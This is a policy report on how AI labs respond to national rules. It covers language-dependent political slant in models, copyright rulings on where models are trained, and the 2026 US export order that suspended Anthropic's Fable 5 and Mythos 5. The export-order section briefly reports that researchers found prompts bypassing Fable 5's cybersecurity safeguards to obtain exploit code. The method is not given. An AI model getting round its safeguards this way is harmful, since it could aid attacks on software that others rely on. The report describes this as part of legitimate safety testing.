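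Chupilkin gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, with one statement in each pair supporting a Russian argument and the other a Ukrainian one. Each model rated its agreement with every statement ten times in every language, which produced 67,200 scores. He then took the average agreement with the Russian side and subtracted the average agreement with the Ukrainian side, giving a scale from −100 to 100.

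| Language of the question | Balance (lower is more pro-Ukrainian) |
| --- | --- |
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but to very different degrees. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that more pro-Ukrainian answers were associated with larger aid to Ukraine relative to the donor's economy (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donor countries). The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38 across 183 countries.

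Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in different languages may have entered the training data, but he did not trace it there. Models may also understand languages like Sango poorly and so give less decisive ratings, which could explain some of the pattern. Poor understanding cannot easily explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since both languages have plenty of written text.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) measured which position models treat as politically neutral in 16 languages and on 14 topics. The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. A chatbot may therefore start from a different position on democracy in Arabic than in another language, before any government asks for changes. The paper's map gives each country the score of its main language, so all the Arabic-speaking countries on it look identical, whatever their governments want.

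*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a test on Swiss politics, found that changing the language barely affected GPT-5.4 and Claude but shifted the politics of Mistral and Llama models. The shifts did not follow the political divide between Switzerland's language regions, so the researchers attributed them to uneven handling of languages. Swiss questions in widely written languages are probably an easier test than questions about a war in 112 languages, which may explain why the results for GPT and Claude differ between the two tests.

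A model's answer can depend on the country named in a question as well as the language of the question. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that models rated an identical policy differently depending on which state endorsed it. Gemini gave much lower ratings when some states were the endorsers, even for an economic policy, while DeepSeek's ratings differed little when it was asked only for a number.

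*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) comes closest to measuring a government's influence. The researchers changed only whether the political activity in a request took place in China, another foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China. A simpler test of whether Chinese models refuse political requests unusually often compared with American ones missed this pattern and gave no statistically significant result.

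These studies varied the language of the question or the country named in it, but not the user's location. They show that answers differ without deliberate localization, but not that a lab has changed answers for users in one country.

### What would show a breach

A fair test of consumer ChatGPT would send the same Arabic question about Emirati politics from an account in the UAE and one in, say, Jordan, along with a matching question about another monarchy. If the two accounts' answers differed only on Emirati politics, language and general caution could not explain the gap. Comparing Arabic answers with English ones would not be enough, because Chupilkin's results suggest that they might differ anyway.

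Models give varying answers to the same question, so researchers would have to repeat it many times. Suppose that ChatGPT mentions the ban on political parties in 90% of its answers in Jordan and 60% in the UAE. These figures are invented. With n answers from each place, the gap divided by its standard error is

(0.9 − 0.6) ÷ √[(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ n].

With 50 answers from each place, this is about 3.7, far more than chance would normally produce. If the UAE figure were 85%, researchers would need about 1,200 answers from each place to be equally sure. Crude censorship can therefore be detected with few answers, but a slight tilt across hundreds of subjects could go undetected by everyone except a well-funded research group.

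OpenAI would break its promise if the UAE version consistently left out information without notifying users. Its policy would allow omissions required by law if users were notified, but a notice would not excuse false statements or unmarked praise.

Outsiders cannot run this test on a version that only officials can use. They would need an official willing to compare its answers with those of a personal account, or a leak of its instructions, its training examples or the contract. Even proof of a political slant might not show a breach, because objectivity is only a default, which organisations can change. Evidence of how the government used the system would be stronger, for instance if it reported employees who asked about dissidents or presented slanted political answers to the public as neutral information.

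## Where models are trained: copyright law and the choice of place

Privacy and safety rules apply to a lab mainly because it has users in a country, but copyright law usually applies where a copy is made. Training involves a lot of copying, because a developer downloads books, photographs and web pages, stores them and feeds them to the model in batches. A company that does all this on servers abroad may escape the copyright law of a country where it sells the finished model. Copyright is therefore a good test of whether companies move training to countries with looser rules.

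A company can also infringe copyright after training, by distributing a model that contains a protected work or by running a chatbot that reproduces one. These acts often happen where the customers are, and recent court cases have depended on whether rights holders can use them to hold a foreign developer liable there.

### What each country allows

Many countries make an exception to copyright for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world* compares the main approaches.

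| Place | Copying works for commercial AI training | Can the owner refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Allowed, within limits | Not in general |
| Singapore | Allowed | Not in general |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Needs a licence, since the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes |
| United States | Depends on whether a court considers it "fair use" | Only by winning in court |

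Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone use a work without permission, including for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. A developer may therefore copy manga pages to extract patterns from them, but not for people to read. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in 2024 that it also does not apply to training intended to make a model reproduce the creative expression in particular works. The exception does not protect a company whose model later produces a recognisable copy.

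Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a developer may mine any work it can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. On the web, owners do this with a machine-readable signal, for example in robots.txt, the file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. The British government proposed a similar opt-out in December 2024. Musicians and writers opposed it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred this option, which left the existing law in place.

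American copyright law is less favourable to AI training than it may look. In 2025 one federal judge accepted the fair-use defence for books that Anthropic had acquired lawfully, but not for pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In a case against Meta, another judge thought that the defence would often fail because AI-written text could flood the market, but ruled for Meta on the evidence. In September 2026 an American appeals court rejected the defence for a company that had copied Thomson Reuters' legal material (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The ruling may not extend to general-purpose models, because that company was building a competing legal tool.

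### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Stability admitted that it had trained the model on at least some of Getty's pictures, but argued that it had done so outside the United Kingdom.

Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim before trial. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the judge saw "strong support" for the view that no training had happened in the UK. She let the claim continue because some of Stability's staff and contractors lived there and the company's internal documents might fill gaps in the evidence, but the documents did not help Getty enough. Stability had trained the model on cloud services, with no reported downloading in the UK (Jones Day's *The UK Getty Trial* (2025)), and most of the servers were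 reportedly in the United States. Getty dropped the claim in its closing submissions in June 2025, complaining that no Stability witness could explain clearly how the company had trained the model, according to Pinsent Masons.

Getty also gave up its claim about the images Stable Diffusion produced, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts Getty had used to generate them. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge insisted that the order say Getty had fought these claims until closing and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later say the court had decided them. English law therefore remains unsettled on whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright. Even a clear answer would be hard to use against a foreign developer, because the copyright owner must prove where the copying happened and the developer holds the records.

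The remaining claim was secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Parliament wrote these rules for goods such as pirated books, and Getty argued that they also covered a file of model weights. In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an electronic file can be an "article" under the law, because otherwise authors would lose protection whenever someone traded copies electronically (Wiggin, 2025). She also treated downloads of the weights in the UK as importation (Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

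Getty lost on the meaning of "infringing copy". Under the statute, an article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability had copied its photographs while making the model, so the model was an infringing copy even if it no longer held any of them. The judge held that an infringing copy must be a copy. An earlier case had found that a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. The model's weights had never held copies of the photographs, because training only adjusted the weights in response to them.

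The small size of the model file supported her view. The experts compared about 220 terabytes of training data with 3.44 gigabytes of weights. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) puts the dataset at 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, so the model has about 0.6 bytes for each image, less than one letter of text takes up. This rules out storing all the images, but a model could still memorise a few that appear many times in its training data. The judge accepted that memorisation happens, but Getty had not shown that it had happened to any of its pictures.

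Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion put its watermarks on images that British users could generate. The place of training made no difference to that claim, since trade mark law protects consumers who see the mark.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement in December 2025, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal does not cover the training claim that Getty abandoned, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. If Getty wins, many downloadable models trained abroad on unlicensed works could become infringing copies once they enter the UK. A lab that keeps its weights on foreign servers and sends UK users only the outputs would probably not be importing anything, so the burden would fall mostly on developers of open-weight models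 and on companies that host models in the UK.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, a German court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine German songs. It showed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o would recite much of the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", a recent German hit. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.

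OpenAI argued that its models store patterns, not texts. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that the judges thought it irrelevant how the model stored the lyrics if a user could get them out. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court applied Germany's data-mining exception to assembling the training data but not to memorisation during training, because a model that keeps a whole lyric has done more than extract information about language. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the model's answers, since OpenAI had chosen the data and simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics.

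Taylor Wessing attributes the different outcomes in London and Munich to differences in proof, a convincing explanation for these two cases. Getty had conceded that the weights stored none of its pictures, so the English judge never had to decide whether a work that users can extract from a model counts as a copy. An English author who could make a model reproduce a chapter might do better than Getty.

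OpenAI appealed in December 2025. The Munich judges had not referred the case to the EU's highest court because they thought European law was clear, but that court has a similar case from Hungary. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, according to the court's adviser, Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court. On 17 December 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on a photographer's claim against the non-profit association that built the 5.85-billion-pair dataset. The case will test how far the data-mining exceptions protect people who assemble training data.

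The order against OpenAI forbids storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and each breach can cost up to €250,000. A lab that runs its models on processors in Germany for customers who want local processing also exposes the weights to German copyright law. Moving the servers out of Germany would not fully solve the problem, because the court also prohibited outputting the lyrics to users.

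### A German ruling on training in the United States

In July 2026 the same court ruled on copying that took place in America, in a case against Suno, an American company whose model writes songs from short descriptions. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can make a company liable in Germany.

The Munich court could hear the claim over Suno's training in America because a special rule lets German collecting societies bring such claims at home. It applied German law to the service and American law to the training (Law Society of Ireland's *German court’s AI ruling ‘remarkable’*), and concluded that Suno's copying was not fair use. Simple prompts made Suno produce songs substantially similar to the originals (JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*), whereas in the American cases that had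 favoured Anthropic and Meta, users could not get substantial parts of the training material out of the models. The court also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting round its download restrictions.

Suno must stop copying six works for training in the United States, storing them in its model and offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. A company that cannot remove six songs from a finished model could retrain it or withdraw it from Germany, and for many companies withdrawal would be cheaper.

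The ruling poses only a limited threat to foreign training. Suno said it was considering an appeal, and a photographer or newspaper publisher probably could not use a rule made for collecting societies. A German court would also need American help to stop anything on an American server. But the ruling shows that training abroad is not a complete defence when a company sells the model locally and users can extract the works from it.

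### The EU's copyright duty for models trained abroad

EU legislators tried to close the gap in the AI Act, which requires model providers to have a copyright policy that includes a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Recital 106 says that this duty applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from weaker rules elsewhere. A&O Shearman describes the duty in the same terms. A California lab offering a model in the EU would have to leave works whose European owners had opted out of its training data, even if it did all its copying outside Europe.

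It is doubtful that the Act requires this. The words about place appear only in a recital, which cannot create a duty. The article requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that law does not normally govern copying in California. A lab could therefore argue that its policy need only cover what it copies in the EU. The Suno case gives this argument some support, because even a court sympathetic to composers applied American law to copying done in the United States. In early 2026, members of the European Parliament called for EU copyright law to apply to all generative models on the market regardless of where developers train them, which suggests they did not think the point was settled.

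The counterargument is that the lab's reading would make the duty nearly pointless. Most providers of frontier models train outside Europe, and the legislators knew this when they wrote the article. A judge who gives weight to the article's purpose could well follow the recital. No court seems to have decided the question.

Enforcement is another weakness. The AI Office can check whether a provider has a policy and fine it if not, but another recital says it should not check compliance work by work. The Act gives a photographer no right to sue. The required summaries of training data might help owners find out whether a lab used their work, but the AI Accountability Lab found that most are too vague for that.

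If the Commission enforced the duty for models trained abroad, the effect would probably be worldwide, because leaving out European works only for European customers would mean training a second model. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to following robots.txt when they crawl the web, and website owners everywhere use that file, so American publishers would also benefit from the European rule.

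### Whether labs have moved their training

No frontier lab is publicly known to have moved its training because of copyright law. This is fairly weak evidence, because labs disclose little about where they train and have no reason to publicize such a motive. But the location of the world's computing power also suggests that copyright law has little effect on where most training happens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI supercomputers, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in its dataset and China about 15%. A frontier training run needs a very large number of advanced chips at one site or a few linked sites, a huge supply of electricity, and investors willing to pay for both. These requirements would keep most training in the two countries whatever British or European copyright law said.

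Japan is a rough test of how much copyright law affects where labs train. Its permissive exception has been in force since 2019, before ChatGPT, but no leading lab trains its frontier models there. If copyright were a major reason for choosing a site, Japan should have attracted at least some of them. Instead, they train in the United States, where lawsuits have already cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. Stability's decision to rent American servers can also be explained without copyright, since much of the available capacity was there.

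The arbitrage is therefore mostly passive. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the Getty case that UK copyright law does not apply to training that AI companies do abroad. Labs that were going to train abroad anyway get this protection without moving anything, so a stricter British training rule would not change their behaviour.

A developer that trains in Britain needs licences that a competitor selling the same kind of model from abroad may not need, a disadvantage that the British government said it wanted to avoid. Google has complained that UK copyright law "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the British AI sector, according to a headline carried by NewsNow's *Copyright Law news*. Google has an obvious interest in looser rules, but developers do have an incentive to train abroad. A&O Shearman points out that a developer can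 rely fully on a lenient country's exception only if it makes and stores every copy there. Getty's claim against Stability lasted two years partly because of where Stability's staff lived, so a cautious company might also keep British employees away from its training data.

Copyright may matter more as governments elsewhere build large data centres. When two sites offer similar chips and power, a difference in legal risk could determine which one a developer chooses.

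### Sora 2 and Japan's complaints

Japan has a lenient rule on training, but in October 2025 it objected to the output of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI had launched Sora 2 with its own social app on 30 September, for invited users in the United States and Canada. People quickly filled the app with clips of Pokémon, Mario and characters from popular anime. OpenAI had reportedly told studios that it would leave their characters available unless they asked it to block them.

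On 3 October Altman announced that OpenAI would give rights holders more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule that already covered people's likenesses. He singled out Japan's creative output and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through. Users soon found that Sora refused many prompts for well-known characters.

A week later, on 10 October, Japan's minister for intellectual property and AI strategy, Minoru Kiuchi, said publicly that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. He called anime and manga irreplaceable treasures. The request had little legal force because Japan's AI law has no fines. On 27 October CODA, an association whose members include the animation company Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. It argued that Japanese law requires permission in advance and does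 not excuse a company when the owner fails to object.

OpenAI made the change for everyone, not just for Japan. Altman addressed rights holders in general, and the app had not launched in Japan. Removing a character only for Japanese users would have given its owner almost no protection, because a video made in Toronto can spread to Tokyo within minutes.

Japan's contribution is harder to judge. Altman's announcement came before the minister's statement and before Hollywood's trade association criticised Sora on 6 October. OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits from American studios, which can claim large damages in American courts. Japanese works were prominent enough for Altman to mention them, but the same policy would have made sense even if Japanese officials had said nothing.

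The concession also applied only to the model's output. Blocking a character requires only a filter, and OpenAI did not announce that it would retrain Sora 2 without Japanese works, as CODA's demand implied it should. Article 30-4 makes that demand difficult to press in Japan, but CODA argues that copying during training may itself infringe if the model later reproduces particular works, much as the Munich court reasoned about lyrics. Even if a Japanese court agreed, CODA would still have to show that Japanese law covers copying on servers abroad, the point on which Getty's training claim failed.

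## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models and the bargaining over access

In the cases so far, a government tried to change a product that a foreign company was selling, or wanted to sell, on its territory. In June 2026 the restriction came from the lab's own government. The US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the two newest models from Anthropic, an American lab, and Anthropic switched them off for all users that evening.

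### A model for selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a trusted-access programme called Project Glasswing, and they could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

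The programme gave defenders a head start on attackers, but Anthropic chose which defenders got it. Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use, and EU institutions could not see the findings. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. Around the end of May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Canada's government received access in early June, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026).

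| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected partners |
| Around 1 June | Anthropic offers ENISA access |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government testing of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
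| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra filters that block many cybersecurity requests, so that Anthropic could offer it to the public.

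### Why a ban on foreigners reached Americans

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. He demanded a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

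American export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that the shutdown was based on nationality because of this "deemed export" rule. OpenAI could satisfy Italy in 2023 by blocking Italian IP addresses, because the Italian order concerned people in Italy. Blocking foreign IP addresses would not have satisfied Lutnick, because it would still have let in a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa.

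Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A lab may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. When a company buys access through a cloud platform, the lab may know nothing about the employees who use it. Earlier that month Anthropic had given itself the right to ask some users for identity documents, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* described these checks as unlikely to bring the model back. A driver's licence, one of the accepted documents, usually doesn't show nationality.

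This is an example of Bradford's non-divisibility. Under a privacy or safety rule, a company that cannot separate its users adopts one worldwide standard and keeps selling. Lutnick's rule was a ban, so the result was a worldwide shutdown. In the decision rule from the first section, D, the cost of running two versions, was in effect infinite that Friday evening. With a few months' notice it would have been lower, because Anthropic could have built a separate service for verified Americans. Anthropic also could not leave the market, as a lab can usually do to escape an expensive foreign rule, because the market was its own country.

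The Commerce Department later limited access by organisation, which Anthropic could check because a lab knows which organisations it has contracts with, even when it knows little about their staff. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

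The negotiation in Washington also made Fable 5 stricter for users worldwide. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter and applied it to all users. In more than 99% of cases, the filter blocks the technique that had worried officials, but it also rejects harmless coding requests more often than before.

### The disputed reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called this a narrow bypass of its safeguards and wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. It later tested other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5,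 and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials described a more serious problem. They believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and they complained that Anthropic had not taken their warnings seriously. A source close to the company denied this and said that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes.

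Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. The public has not seen that evaluation, but Anthropic named the models it tested, so others can check its claim. Anthropic also wrote that the department's testers had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the technical case for a ban was weak. The dispute ended with one new filter and promises of closer cooperation, which fits the officials' complaint about Anthropic's conduct better than it fits a technical concern.

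The order also relied on a new legal theory. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to exporters of chips to China, according to Just Security, but *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models. Lawyers had not generally regarded foreign use of software on an American server as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the department may have been controlling answers the models had not yet written, although the department had said that potential access is not a release.

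Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said none had to. House members asked in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether other developers would receive the same treatment. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the theory was still untested when the department withdrew the order.

### What foreign users got back

The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the US government, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power to test them.

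Fable 5 returned for everyone, but Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations. Although the licence requirement had been lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an order, limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. The model became publicly available on 9 July. GovAI had counted no late public releases in Europe from January to May 2026, but its data ended just before the US government intervened.

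### ENISA's five-month wait

EU politicians had been pressing Anthropic since the spring. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, to demand access for ENISA. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if necessary, once the AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

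Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that they were discussing how to guarantee secure access on the European side, so Europe probably caused some of the delay. Then the American order interrupted the talks. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement of Mythos and, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), three months after Anthropic's selected partners.

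OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already given the agency its GPT-5.6-Cyber model. OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the launch on 3 September. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic, however, because OpenAI was already selling Astra to businesses, whereas Anthropic has never put Mythos on general sale.

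ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission is preparing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The platform might shorten the next negotiation over access.

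### How other governments responded

In Canada, the loudest reaction came from business. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Commentators urged middle powers to seek guaranteed access to foreign models.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". At the G7 summit in Évian that month, European leaders met both Trump and Anthropic's chief executive but did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI also reported that industrial companies including BAE Systems planned to design Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model.

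The EU sought both to expand its own computing capacity and to cooperate with the US. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, large computing centres for AI, with up to 10 billion euros of public money. A few weeks earlier, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing for AI, after France dropped its opposition. Brookings cites the French objection as an example of Europe's fragmentation.

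Japan and South Korea had joined Pax Silica earlier, which Brookings reads as a sign that middle powers still turn to Washington by default, even though they trust it less. Both also support national models. Japan's project, Noetra, has 44 investors and focuses on AI for robots, factories and other physical systems. In South Korea, domestic groups compete for public support. Epoch AI listed eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to the Korean science ministry. Eight is a lot for a country of South Korea's size, but Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones, so South Korean customers who lost Fable 5 had no domestic equivalent.

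### What insurance would cost

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, puts prices on several of the remedies. They describe their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Remedy | Indicative cost | If Washington repeated the June order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres in exchange for guaranteed access | Nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, which foreign investors may share | Works only if the US government honours the guarantee |
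| Local processors for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Works for open-weight models, not for a model the lab controls |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model, plus processors | Works, with a weaker model |
| Pooled frontier model | About $500 billion over four years, in Leicht's plan | Works while the supply of chips lasts |

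The UAE has come closest to trading data centres for access. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, at home and abroad, and agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The order of 12 June initially had no exemption for allies, so a similar order would override any promise a lab had made to the UAE. Only the US government could guarantee access against such an order, and a later administration could withdraw the guarantee.

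Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with it. Still, a country that hosts a large data centre has leverage that a mere customer lacks, because a lab short of computing capacity would struggle to replace it.

Running a model on local processors protects a country from an American order only if the country also controls the model. OpenAI's inference residency does not give a country that control, since OpenAI can withdraw the model from a data centre in Abu Dhabi as easily as from one in Texas. Lutnick's licence requirement also covered transfers within a foreign country.

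An open-weight model avoids this problem, because nobody can switch off a copy. In July, the British and American testing institutes showed how much capability a country would give up by relying on one. They tested Kimi K3, then a new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on a simulated company network that takes an expert about 20 hours to break into.

| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
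| --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser-engine flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |

The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. The gap also changes with every release. But these abilities matter to a ministry that wants to find flaws before attackers do, and its opponents may have the stronger model.

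Relying on open-weight models as a fallback also has political risks. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended them after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese ones. China could also stop its labs from publishing their best work. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights, and machines to run them, rather than count on downloading the weights later.

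Training a rival to the newest American models would cost roughly ten times as much as matching the best model of a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. The newest model would thus cost 3.5 times as much as last year's did, and matching last year's would now cost about 1/2.8 as much, which makes the gap about tenfold (3.5 × 2.8 ≈ 9.8). This ignores the know-how of the leading labs, which a country cannot simply buy, but it explains why many governments can realistically aim for a model a year behind the frontier but not for the frontier itself.

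Even a costly programme still depends on American hardware. Japan's Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which the US government could also restrict. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Brookings estimates that a joint effort by middle powers would cost several hundred billion dollars, even if it aimed only at industrial and physical AI, and that European funding instruments can plausibly supply tens of billions.

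Washington might also object to a joint effort. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar countries in Pax Silica from joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The letter was evidently aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could cover a pooled European and Asian model. It is not known whether the department sent it.

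### Whether regulation helps a country bargain

The best evidence that regulation helps is ENISA's eventual access. The Commission had said it would use its new powers if necessary, and the agency had the model less than six weeks after they took effect on 2 August. However, Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, though it may have done so because it expected them. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure mattered.

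Other evidence suggests that labs can be more guarded with regulators. RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Anthropic let the British institute, which cannot fine anyone, test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Canada, which has no binding law for model developers, had Mythos three months before ENISA did. But this access may also be due to other things, such as the British institute's expertise or the two countries' close intelligence ties with the United States. OpenAI's quick cooperation with ENISA also shows that a strict law does not necessarily deter a lab.

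The EU's powers are poorly suited to bargaining over access. The Commission can inspect a model or keep it off the market, but the AI Act does not entitle a European bank or power company to use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems. The threat of exclusion is strong against a lab that wants to sell in Europe, but it gives the Commission little leverage when the lab or its government is already withholding the model.

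The same limit applies to market size. Labs earn much of their revenue abroad, which Woodward and Rogoyski think makes them unwilling to cut off foreign customers. But the Commerce Department, which does not lose those sales, made the decision on 12 June. Fable 5 became unavailable at the same time in the EU, which has a strict AI law, and in countries without one. No ally is publicly known to have influenced its return, which Anthropic negotiated with Washington.

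Regulation could hurt a country's access to the best models if Washington retaliated. The administration already treats European technology rules as a trade dispute, and it could make access part of that dispute. There is no public sign that it did so in June, when it treated allies the same whether or not they regulate AI.

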